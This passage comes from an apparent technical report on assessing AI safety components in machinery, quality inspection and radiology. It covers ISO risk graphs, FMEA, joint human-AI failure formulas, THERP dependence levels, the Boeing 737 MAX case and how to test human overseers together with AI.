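The arm must therefore start to respond when the person is at least 3.1 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors and outstretched hands. If a neural network needs another 0.2 seconds to identify a person, the distance grows by about 0.7 metres, so a network that recognises everyone can still fail if it does so too late.

### Why learned components fit these schemes badly

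A neural network trained to recognise people can miss someone who is crouching or wearing a coat the same colour as the floor, even when every component is working. A camera system could have hardware reliable enough for level d and still miss one worker in 200.

Machinery standards, like those for aircraft, rely on disciplined development to keep mistakes out of ordinary software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, explains why this works less well for machine learning. The system's behaviour depends more on data than on a specification, and nobody can fully specify what a person looks like in every posture and light. If the training data leave out an important case, the model will be wrong about it. Adding data that mostly show common situations can make this worse, because the model may then neglect rare but critical ones. The report also notes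 that one behaviour of a model is difficult to separate from the rest. A developer who retrains a network to recognise crouching workers therefore needs to check that it still recognises standing ones.

ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some forbid it. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI software. The CEN (2022) report on machine learning in machinery excludes AI safety systems such as safety-related sensors. A manufacturer can therefore follow all the usual machinery standards and still have no agreed way to assure a camera that uses a neural network to detect people.

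TR 5469 offers a way to sort AI by how it is used. The factory examples in the table are illustrations:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make decisions automatically | A camera system decides when to slow the arm |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but cannot make its decisions | Software looks for early signs of a failing sensor |
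| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool generates code for the safety controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A tool helps to develop a fault display for technicians |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | Software slows the arm early, so that a light curtain has to stop it less often |
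| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | Software plans the week's production |

A second scale rates how well the AI technology can meet safety requirements. Class I is for AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. A simple model of a well-understood physical process might qualify, but a large network that recognises people probably would not. When developers cannot show compliance directly, the report suggests choosing the properties that matter for the application and deriving acceptance criteria for them.

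A technical report only informs, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts. DIN's project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The second part will give guidance, and the third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, examples of application. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

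### The Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving" components

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027. It affects who must assess a product rather than which performance level the product needs. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess six categories of higher-risk products. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such systems built in. A people-detecting camera sold separately could be in the first of these categories, and a finished robot cell with the same camera built in could be in the second.

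When the European Commission considers changing the list, it must weigh severity, exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm, much like a designer using the risk graph. It must also consider how many people could be hurt, which the graph leaves out. A product with a serious inherent risk belongs among those that need outside assessment if, for instance, harmonised standards are lacking or nobody is sure how to assess a new technology. Machine learning seems to meet both conditions.

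The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the term describes what a system can do, regardless of when it learned to do it. On that reading, a network that finished learning before sale counts as self-evolving. But a passage of the regulation quoted by IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. That wording fits a product that keeps changing after sale much better.

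The question matters because a manufacturer would normally freeze a safety network before selling it. If frozen networks don't count, a manufacturer might avoid compulsory outside assessment for a component that is just as hard to verify. Cristal Standards has the better argument on safety, but its opponents' reading of the wording is more natural. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a cautious manufacturer would plan for outside assessment.

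The French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP points out that manufacturers should be free to rely on standards for the AI Act until the Commission adds the AI requirements that the 2026 changes call for. However, this option is of little use while most of those standards are unfinished.

### Example: a robot cell that slows when someone approaches

In one manufacturing project that Preston and colleagues reviewed, researchers used machine learning to detect people near a robot by camera. In an invented example, a robot arm moves 20-kilogram castings at two metres per second. Twice an hour, a worker walks into the cell for a minute to change a pallet. Instead of a fence, the cell has an AI vision system that slows the arm to a quarter of a metre per second whenever it detects someone within four metres.

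The casting could crush the worker's skull, so the severity is S2. Two one-minute visits an hour are within the limits for F1. The worker could not dodge the arm when it moves at full speed, so avoidance is P2. With these three ratings, the risk graph gives level d.

The designer has to judge the worker's chances of avoiding the arm at full speed. The arm slows to a quarter of a metre per second only if the vision system works, and the graph is used to determine how reliable that system must be. The designer might prefer P1 because anyone can step away from the arm at the slower speed, but choosing it, which would lower the level to c, would assume that the vision system had worked.

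Now suppose that the cell handles foam seals with a light, padded arm that can do no worse than bruise someone. The speed, the vision system and the worker's visits stay the same, and only the severity changes:

| | Heavy castings | Foam seals |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2 | S1 |
| Exposure and avoidance | F1, P2 | F1, P2 |
| Required performance level | d | b |
| Upper limit on dangerous failures | 1 per million hours | 1 per 100,000 hours |
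| The same limit applied to missed people | 1 in 2 million visits | 1 in 200,000 visits |
| Visits without a miss needed to support that claim | 6 million | 600,000 |

The last two rows go beyond ISO 13849-1, in which the hourly rate mainly covers hardware failures. They show how much evidence it would take to hold the network to the same limit, using the 3/*n* rule of thumb. A cell that runs 4,000 hours a year has 8,000 visits, so collecting the evidence would take 750 years for the castings and 75 years for the seals. A manufacturer could shorten this by pooling visits from many similar cells or using realistic simulations.

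Engineers usually assign the safety function to a device they already know how to assure, such as a light curtain at performance level d that stops the arm. The AI can still slow the arm when someone is farther away, which puts it at usage level C. If the AI misses a worker, the result is a sudden stop rather than a crushing injury. The light curtain is an independent safeguard only if it does not rely on the AI's camera.

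The required level can also rise after installation. If production speeds up and the worker has to enter five times an hour, exposure becomes F2 and the castings cell needs level e. A vision system may encourage more frequent entry, because managers who trust it have less reason to keep people out. Needless slowdowns are also a problem, because workers on a quota have an obvious motive to cover a camera that slows the arm for every passing forklift. DGUV notes that designers must now minimise any motive to defeat a safety function.

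The designer has to check ISO 10218 before relying on the graph, because if a product standard specifies a performance level for a safety function, the designer uses that level.

### Failure mode and effects analysis for defective parts

To deal with defective parts, manufacturers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through the production process step by step and lists how each step could go wrong, what might cause this and what the effect would be. It then gives each entry three ratings from 1 to 10:

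- Severity is how bad the effect would be for the user of the product or for workers.
- Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise.
- Detection is how likely the existing checks are to find the problem in time. A high rating means that they will probably miss it.

Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and works on the entries with the highest numbers first. Good detection can therefore offset high severity. For example, a crack in a brake part with ratings of 10, 4 and 3 scores 120, while a common scratch with ratings of 3, 8 and 6 scores 144, so the team would work on the scratch first.

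The American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the multiplication in their joint 2019 handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The table assigns each entry a high, medium or low priority for action. The crack now gets high priority, while the scratch gets medium priority.

An AI inspector and a human re-checker mainly affect the detection rating. They cannot make a crack less dangerous, and they reduce occurrence only if someone uses their findings to improve the casting process. The analysis also needs entries for the AI inspector itself, because inspection can fail. One failure mode is passing a cracked part, and possible causes include a new lamp, an oil film or castings with a different surface finish. TR 5469 also applies this kind of analysis to training a model.

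### Example: visual inspection of brake parts

Suppose a factory makes a million brake callipers a year, the parts that press the brake pads against the disc, and 100 of the callipers are cracked. An AI system checks photographs of every calliper. It misses 2% of the cracked ones and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones.

The company does not want to scrap 10,000 good callipers, so it has a person re-check everything the AI rejects. The re-checker releases 95% of the good callipers and 5% of the cracked ones.

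| | AI alone | AI with re-check of rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked callipers the AI passes | 2 | 2 |
| Cracked callipers the re-checker releases | – | 5 |
| Cracked callipers that leave the factory | 2 | 7 |
| Good callipers scrapped | 10,000 | 500 |

The re-checker, who sees only the callipers the AI rejects, saves 9,500 good ones but more than triples the number of cracked ones on the road. Like a radiologist who reads only the marked scans, this person cannot catch any of the AI's misses. Fewer than one in 100 of the rejected callipers is cracked, so the re-checker has good reason to expect a false alarm. This check makes detection worse, so a company is wrong to improve its detection rating because "a human checks the AI".

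If the person checked the passed callipers instead, they would be checking the group that contains the missed cracks, but finding them would be almost impossible. Only two of some 990,000 callipers would be cracked, and those two would likely have the faintest cracks. A different kind of test, such as ultrasound, would probably help more, because a crack that hardly shows in a photograph may still reflect sound.

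To see what severity does, replace the crack with a scratch in the paint that is equally common and equally hard to find:

| | Crack | Scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 10 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 4 |
| Detection | 4 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 160 | 48 |
| Priority in the 2019 handbook | High | Low |
| Result of seven escapes a year | Seven cars whose brakes may fail | Perhaps a few complaints |
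| Reasonable response | Make cracks rarer, add a different kind of test, and stop releasing rejected callipers by eye | Keep the present inspection |

Even if an excellent re-checker improved the crack's detection rating from 6 to 3, the handbook would still give the crack high priority, although its risk priority number would halve from 240 to 120. The company can lower the priority by changing the casting process so that fewer callipers crack.

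Unlike the risk graph, FMEA does not produce a required failure rate, so the manufacturer and its customer have to agree on how many cracked callipers are tolerable and what evidence would show that the system meets that limit. The Machinery Regulation probably does not help, because the inspection system protects drivers rather than people near the machine, and the regulation excludes motor vehicles and most of their parts. It is also unclear how the AI Act's amended definition of a safety component applies, because brake inspection is quality control but its failure can endanger lives.

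The evidence is hard to collect. To support a claim that the AI misses fewer than 2% of cracks, the company must test it on about 150 cracked callipers without a miss, and its foundry takes a year and a half to produce that many. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 1,000 would take 3,000 cracked callipers, or 30 years of production. The company could crack some callipers on purpose, but it would then have to show that they look like the ones that crack in production.

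## Deciding how far to rely on the human overseer

The re-checker in the brake factory lets more cracked parts through, while a radiologist who reads every scan may catch most of the bleeds that a CT tool misses, so an assessor cannot value every human check equally. Credit for oversight is the reduction in assessed risk that a provider claims because it expects a person to catch or correct the AI's errors. To decide how much credit to allow, the assessor has to estimate how often the person catches those errors and how often they overrule the AI when it is right.

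### The joint failure formula

The expected number of joint failures is the sum of two products:

Expected joint failures = AI errors × P(human misses the error, given that the AI erred) + correct AI outputs × P(human wrongly overrides the output, given that the AI was correct)

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents a model of this form for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays.

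The following numbers for the head-CT tool are invented. Of 1,000 patients with a bleed, the tool marks 950 and misses 50. A radiologist working without the tool would miss 5% of the 1,000, which is also 50. With the tool, the radiologist wrongly dismisses 1% of the 950 correct marks, or 9.5 on average. Suppose for now that the radiologist is as good at finding the tool's misses as at finding bleeds in general, and so overlooks 5% of them:

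(50 × 0.05) + (950 × 0.01) = 2.5 + 9.5 = 12

Of 1,000 bleeds, the radiologist and the tool together miss 12, while either alone would miss 50. Most of the 12 are bleeds that the tool marked correctly but the radiologist dismissed, so a better tool would hardly help. Even if it found all 1,000, the radiologist would still dismiss ten. Strigini and colleagues show that, in general, improving the machine cannot bring the failure rate below the rate at which people fail when the machine is right.

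The example covers only patients who have a bleed. The hospital needs a second calculation for patients without one, for whom a joint failure is a false alarm that someone acts on.

### Why the miss rate must be conditional on an AI error

The 5% miss rate comes from a radiologist reading all 1,000 scans. The formula requires the radiologist's miss rate on the 50 scans where the tool failed, which can be much higher.

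One reason is that the same scans may be hard for both the tool and the radiologist. Suppose that 900 of the bleeds are obvious and 100 are faint. Working separately, each misses 10 obvious bleeds and 40 faint ones, which is still 50 in all. But because the radiologist misses 40% of faint bleeds, they would be expected to miss 16 of the 40 that the tool missed. The radiologist now also misses about a third of all the bleeds the tool misses, and the expected number of joint failures rises from 12 to about 26, although neither has influenced the other.

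Strigini and colleagues express this effect as a covariance, which measures how far the two failure rates rise and fall together from case to case:

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

The covariance can also be negative, as when a tool is especially good at finding the bleeds that radiologists overlook. Such a tool could be very useful even if it did worse than other tools on the rest.

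The other reason is that the AI can influence the overseer's judgement. A radiologist who sees no marks on a scan may look at it less carefully. The makers of the breast X-ray software tried to prevent this by telling users emphatically not to treat its output as a diagnosis, and by showing its marks only on low-resolution copies. Strigini and colleagues still would not assume that the software left users' judgement unaffected, because users might still have been able to look at the marks first.

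An assessor can estimate the effect of scans being difficult for both the tool and radiologists by giving the same scans to each separately. The tool's influence on radiologists appears only when they work with it.

Conditional rates also help a developer decide what to improve. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic rates, in which 90% of cancers are easy to find and 10% are difficult. The reader and the software together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. The difference arises because readers depend more on the software in difficult cases. They miss 40% of difficult cancers when the software is right and 90% when it is wrong, compared with 14% and 18% of easy ones.

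### A scale of dependence from nuclear power

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task. One of its most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann developed for nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out the method in a draft handbook in 1980 and a final version in 1983. THERP has five levels of dependence between one action and the next.

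*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the equations for the five levels. In the table, *k* is the chance that a person fails at the second task taken by itself. The last three columns apply the equations to the head-CT example, with *k* at 5%.

| Dependence | Chance of failing, given that the first action failed | With *k* = 5% | Tool's 50 misses that the radiologist also misses | All missed bleeds, including 9.5 wrongly dismissed |
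|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 5% | 2.5 | 12 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 9.75% | 4.9 | 14 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 18.6% | 9.3 | 19 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 52.5% | 26.3 | 36 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 50 | 60 |

Each equation is a weighted average of *k* and certain failure (a probability of 1). The weight on certain failure is 1/20 at the low level, 1/7 at the moderate level and 1/2 at the high level.

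A radiologist without the tool misses 50 bleeds, so the tool helps at every level except complete dependence. The break-even point is where the pair also misses 50:

9.5 + 50 × *c* = 50, so *c* = 0.81

If the radiologist also misses more than 81% of what the tool misses, the pair does worse than the radiologist alone. This threshold assumes that the radiologist wrongly dismisses 1% of the tool's correct marks. If the radiologist dismissed 3%, the threshold would fall to 43%.

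### Choosing a level

Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. Under the NRC's guidelines, dependence increases when two actions are close together in time or place, when they serve the same function, and when the people involved have similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should use the higher one.

The handbook illustrates this with a person checking their own tax return. If they repeat the sums immediately and in the same way, the check is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding the columns from bottom to top instead of top to bottom reduces the dependence, and waiting a day can remove it for arithmetic. Waiting helps much less with an ambiguous instruction, because the person will probably misread it the same way again.

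By the same reasoning, a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the tool's marks might have low or moderate dependence, since a bleed too faint for the tool to detect may also be hard for the radiologist to see. A radiologist who first sees that the tool marked nothing, and then glances through the scan, might have high dependence. If radiologists open only the marked scans, dependence is complete.

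Assuming independence can produce a very large error. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments. If each calibration had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician uses the same test equipment for all three and has a 1% chance of setting it up wrongly. The analysts judged that, after a wrong setup, the technician would adjust the first instrument without suspicion but would become suspicious at the second nine times out of ten. All three would then be wrong one time in a thousand. The analysts estimated these chances directly instead of using the equations, as the NRC recommends whenever an analyst has more confidence in a direct estimate.

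The equations have a weak basis. Yang and Park note that nobody documented a technical reason for the weights, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades even though the handbook recommended revising them. They tried to estimate the weights from errors that student operators made on a nuclear plant simulator. In their eight example pairs of actions, the estimated weight given to certain failure ranged from about 20% to 100%, which suggests that the low and moderate levels may be too optimistic. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, in every pair at least one participant had failed at both actions, and the researchers had to assume the basic error rate. They call the analysis preliminary.

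THERP was also designed for successive human actions, so applying it to a person checking an AI extends it beyond its original use. Its equations cover only positive dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely. Herberger and Boring also describe negative dependence, in which an error makes later success more likely. For example, if the tool marks a bleed outside the skull, the radiologist may check its other results more carefully.

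In a more recent NRC model, the assessor considers how the first failure changes the context of later actions. This suits the head-CT case well because when the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist loses a cue, and if the hospital sorts scans by the tool's score, the scan also moves down the list. An assessor can use the THERP levels to see how much the result depends on the overseer, but not to determine which level is correct for a particular hospital.

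### Testing the assumption of independence

Radpour's case for judging AI by joint reliability depends on how far the human overseer can be relied on. In the laboratory example, the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. The figure of 6% for hazards that both miss assumes that their errors are independent.

With high dependence, the THERP equation predicts that the person misses 60% of the hazards that the AI overlooks, so the pair misses 18% of all hazards, hardly better than the person's own 20%. With complete dependence, the pair misses 30%, and the person would do better without the AI. Even if the errors are independent, the share of missed hazards rises from 6% to 13% when the person wrongly overrides one in ten of the AI's correct warnings.

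Radpour argues that human and AI errors are largely uncorrelated when the AI has an advisory role, because software does not get tired or grow used to bad practice. This is plausible for lapses of attention, since there is no particular reason to expect the AI to miss an obvious hazard that a researcher overlooks at the end of a long day. It is less plausible for hazards that are hard to recognise, which both may miss. Fatigue can also make the errors correlated, because a tired person may be more likely to accept the AI's answer without checking it.

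Radpour acknowledges that errors are most dangerous when they are correlated, as when people defer to a wrong output, but gives no measurements of correlation. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that a human and an AI can do better together, but it does not show that their errors were independent.

The argument is stronger for a badly tired person. In another of Radpour's examples, someone on a night shift who misses 50% of hazards works with the same AI. Even if their misses were completely dependent, the pair would miss only 30%, provided that the person acts on every correct warning. A mediocre AI can therefore help a poor overseer considerably even when their misses are not at all independent, but the improvement comes from the AI rather than the oversight.

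### What must hold before the assessor gives credit

Before estimating a miss rate, an assessor should check whether the overseer could catch the error at all. The table shows how five conditions for this apply to the head-CT tool.

| Condition | What it means here | A reason to refuse credit |
|---|---|---|
| The error is detectable | The bleed is visible on images that the radiologist opens | The hospital removes unmarked scans from the reading list |
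| There is enough time | The radiologist can correct the result before delay makes the injury worse | The ward sends patients home as soon as the tool reports no bleed |
| The person has the skill and authority | The reader can recognise faint bleeds and may overrule the tool | A junior doctor needs a senior colleague's approval, and nobody answers at night |
| The workload allows it | There is time for a full reading of every scan | The rota allows one minute per scan |
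| The intervention works | The correction reaches the treating doctor and changes the treatment | The corrected report stays in the archive |

All five conditions must hold. If each holds in 95% of the cases in which the earlier ones held, all five hold in only 77% of cases. About 11 of the tool's 50 misses then get through, compared with 2.5 if all five held in 95% of cases.

How easily people notice an error depends on its size. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of older research on how people detect failures, describes a 1977 experiment by Gai and Curry in which two pilots monitored automated landings in a simulator. The researchers introduced errors into two instruments, and the pilots noticed large errors faster than small ones. The sample was tiny, but the result matters for AI because a slightly wrong output may still be dangerous. For example, an air traffic controller will probably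 question a proposed gap of zero miles between two aircraft, but may accept three miles where five are needed.

A provider may also count a second human check as a safeguard, but a written procedure is weak evidence that the check is effective. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a consultancy's blog post, reports a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which compliance with mandatory double-checking was above 90%, but only 1% of the checks were truly independent. Staff could therefore comply without giving the patient the protection of a separate check. The post also describes interviews in which intensive-care nurses mentioned difficulty finding a second checker, competing priorities and complacency about routine checks.

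The cautious starting point is to give the overseer no credit and assume that every AI error gets past them. In the head-CT example, this gives 60 missed bleeds. The provider can then try to justify a lower figure with evidence about the people who will do the work. To claim high dependence, the provider would need evidence that radiologists catch about half of the tool's misses, and to claim independence, it would need evidence that they catch 95%.

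### Why people lose awareness when they only monitor

A person who meets all five conditions on the first day may not keep meeting them. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), states that people cannot effectively overcome the limits of AI when they are "out of the loop". Automation lowers their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next), so they perform worse when they have to take over.

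A controller who sequences aircraft by hand builds this awareness by making each decision. She knows why the third aircraft is slow, because she told its crew to reduce speed. If an AI gives the instructions, she sees the same aircraft on the same screen but has to work out why they are positioned as they are. She may not try until something looks wrong, when she has less time and the problem is harder. She also gets less practice at sequencing.

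Monitoring is harder when errors are rare. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, the 1,000 bleeds in the example come from 20,000 scans, and the tool misses one bleed in every 400 scans. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day will encounter a miss about once every eight working days. Radiologists who overlook a miss may never find out, so they mostly learn from experience that the tool is right. Strigini and colleagues also note that readers may see too few of the software's misses to notice a change in how often it fails.

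Having radiologists read each scan before seeing the tool's marks keeps them involved in the task, but it loses much of the time the tool might have saved. A hospital that bought the tool to clear a backlog therefore has a reason to abandon the practice. HFES recommends giving people real-time information about the AI, providing a safe fallback state and testing the human and AI together. A safe fallback is especially useful because it gives the person time to understand the situation before acting, though an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help as a robot arm can.

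### The Boeing 737 MAX

An optimistic assumption about pilots contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The automation involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed a fixed rule and did not use machine learning. The case is still relevant to AI because Boeing had to make the same kind of judgement about how people would respond when the automation was wrong.

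The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that judgement in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal surface at the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again after five seconds if the reading was still high. It relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

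Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two severity classes below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

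ThePrint reports that Boeing expected pilots to recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. This expected response time was one reason for the "major" rating, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. But Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. Airline pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

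Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the tail surface directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. In real flight, the sensor fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the airline crews faced several problems at once instead of the one clear problem the test pilots had.

Crews encountered the fault on three flights:

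| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the day before the first crash | After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they cut the electric power to the tail surface | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | They countered more than 20 nose-down movements, but not the last few in full | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | They cut the power, but the nose still pulled down; the power later appears to have come back on, and MCAS acted again | 157 people died |

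On the first flight, a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew what to do. Like the nurse who noticed the drowsy patient, he was not a planned safeguard. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew lacked a useful clue.

The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed. In terms of the joint failure formula, Boeing had estimated the wrong conditional probability. It tested how pilots respond when the tail surface moves unexpectedly, but it needed to know how they respond when a faulty sensor moves it and sets off misleading alarms. The sensor fault caused the automation to fail and made the pilots less able to correct it, which is a direct source of dependence between the two failures. Similarly, a scan blurred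 by movement can make the CT tool miss a bleed and make the bleed harder for the radiologist to see.

The optimistic assumption lowered the severity class, which reduced the evidence that Boeing needed. The House committee's staff concluded that treating MCAS as safety-critical would have brought more scrutiny from the FAA.

An assessor has to consider the crews that airlines actually employ, whose experience varies. Both pilots of Lion Air 610 had more than 4,000 hours on Boeing 737s, while the first officer of the Ethiopian aircraft had 207. Some commentators blamed the crews or the airlines' maintenance for the crashes, and a more experienced crew might have saved one of the flights. But the NTSB notes that experts generally want aircraft designs to limit the consequences of human error.

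The NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, they consider every alert that could accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

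Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because people are mostly unable to provide it. He argued that the rules can then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues cite Green when they acknowledge that people may sometimes be unable to provide oversight.

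The head-CT example shows how this could happen in a hospital. Suppose the radiologist also misses 90% of the bleeds the tool misses. Together they then miss about 55 bleeds, compared with 50 before the hospital bought the tool. The hospital could still truthfully say that its radiologists catch some of the tool's errors, since they find five of the 50 bleeds it misses, and might present this as proof that oversight works.

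One reply to Green is that removing the human would often make things worse. With high dependence, the radiologist still catches about 24 of the tool's 50 misses, which is a good reason to keep a radiologist once the hospital has decided to use the tool. But this does not address Green's main concern, which is whether having an overseer persuades organisations to use systems they should reject. To decide whether to use the tool at all, the hospital should compare the radiologist and tool together with a radiologist working alone.

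Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it requires accuracy, robustness and risk management as well as oversight, so a provider cannot legally substitute a human overseer for a sound system. But other assessments, such as the classification of medical software, do allow a partial substitution.

Gaube and colleagues' framework is a more practical reply. They treat oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system because it cannot address every risk, and they judge it by how much it reduces harm. This is close to Green's own proposal to require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. This evidence may be easier to get in a hospital than in many government offices, because a follow-up scan can show whether a radiologist was right, while officials may disagree about which decision was fair.

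Green's objection is therefore strongest where a provider claims credit for the overseer without evidence. An assessor can answer it by refusing that credit, even where the law still requires an overseer. The provider then has to show that the risk is acceptable even if the overseer catches nothing.

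## Testing the human and the AI together

A provider that wants credit for human oversight has to show how often its overseers catch the AI's errors. Testers measure this by giving people cases in which the AI is sometimes wrong and counting the errors they miss. Watching normal work would take too long. The head-CT tool's misses, for example, are too rare to estimate a rate from a few weeks of scan reading.

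### What to compare

A full test of the head-CT tool has three arms, which is the researchers' word for the conditions they compare:

| Arm | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Radiologists without the tool | How many bleeds the hospital misses today |
| The tool without radiologists | Which bleeds the tool misses |
| Radiologists with the tool | How many of the tool's misses they catch, and how many of its correct marks they dismiss |

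All three arms should use the same scans. The same radiologists can read them with and without the tool, as long as half the radiologists start with the tool and enough weeks pass between readings for them to forget the scans. The last arm provides the two human error rates used in the joint failure formula.

Leaving out the arm that tests the AI alone can hide a trial's most useful result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only their usual resources. The two groups scored 76% and 74%. The model did well when it worked alone, and without that result it would have looked almost useless. The physicians had good advice available and mostly failed to benefit from it. A hospital with that problem needs to change how its doctors use the model, and buying a better one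 might achieve little.

### Who takes part

The participants should resemble the people who will do the work, including the newest doctor on the night rota, because a provider that tests only its best radiologists will probably overestimate how well its safeguard works.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much experience can matter. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

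| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, which is roughly high dependence on the nuclear industry's scale. The inexperienced readers were wrong in 80% of those cases, which probably puts them between high and complete dependence. Harder mammograms could explain part of the difference, because the figures compare cases with right and wrong suggestions rather than readers with and without AI. The 30% error rate was also unrealistic. An error rate that high should make people suspicious, and they might be even less prepared for errors from a more reliable product.

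### Realistic conditions

People who have plenty of time and know they are being tested are likely to check more carefully than they would at work. Testers should therefore copy the real job's workload, including its interruptions and quotas. For example, if a hospital's rota allows three minutes per scan, the test should allow the same.

According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of language models for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. These don't fully test how a doctor works with the AI, because a written case already contains the relevant facts. In a live consultation, the doctor has to decide what to ask while the AI's suggestions come in, which leaves less attention for checking them.

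The test should also include everything else that happens when the AI fails, such as the misleading alarms that Boeing left out of its simulator trials.

### Choosing the errors to plant

Testers can invent errors or use ones the AI has made. They can easily invent one, for example by deleting the tool's mark from a scan with an obvious bleed. This measures how far a missing mark misleads the radiologist, but underestimates the danger because the bleeds the tool actually misses tend to be fainter. The arm in which the tool works alone is the better source of errors because it yields genuine misses.

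A system still in development has produced few real errors to study, so its designers have to work out how it might fail. The European research project HAIKU developed a method for this in aviation. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, the prototype aid for sequencing aircraft.

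The method brings together the designer, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and people who do the job. They work through 160 questions on topics such as the display, trust and what happens when the AI fails. They then draw a diagram of what the controller and the AI each know and do at every moment, which shows where the two could fail to match. Finally, they search the diagram for failures in the procedures, the equipment, the surroundings and the people. Each analysis takes one to five days.

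For the sequencing aid, this produced several scenarios that testers could turn into planted errors:

- The connection to the controller's screen fails, and the screen goes on showing an old sequence.
- An aircraft from a flying school turns up unannounced, and the aid leaves it out of the sequence.
- The aid changes the sequence just as one controller hands over to another.

The failed connection would make an especially good test, because an old sequence looks like any other sequence.

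HAIKU's method finds weaknesses early, but it does not measure how often controllers catch errors. One of the 160 questions is whether the display makes it clear that a situation is resolved. The team answered yes, although some participants in the first validation exercise had missed the arrows that signal a new sequence. An assessor would want to know how many participants missed the arrows and what those participants did next.

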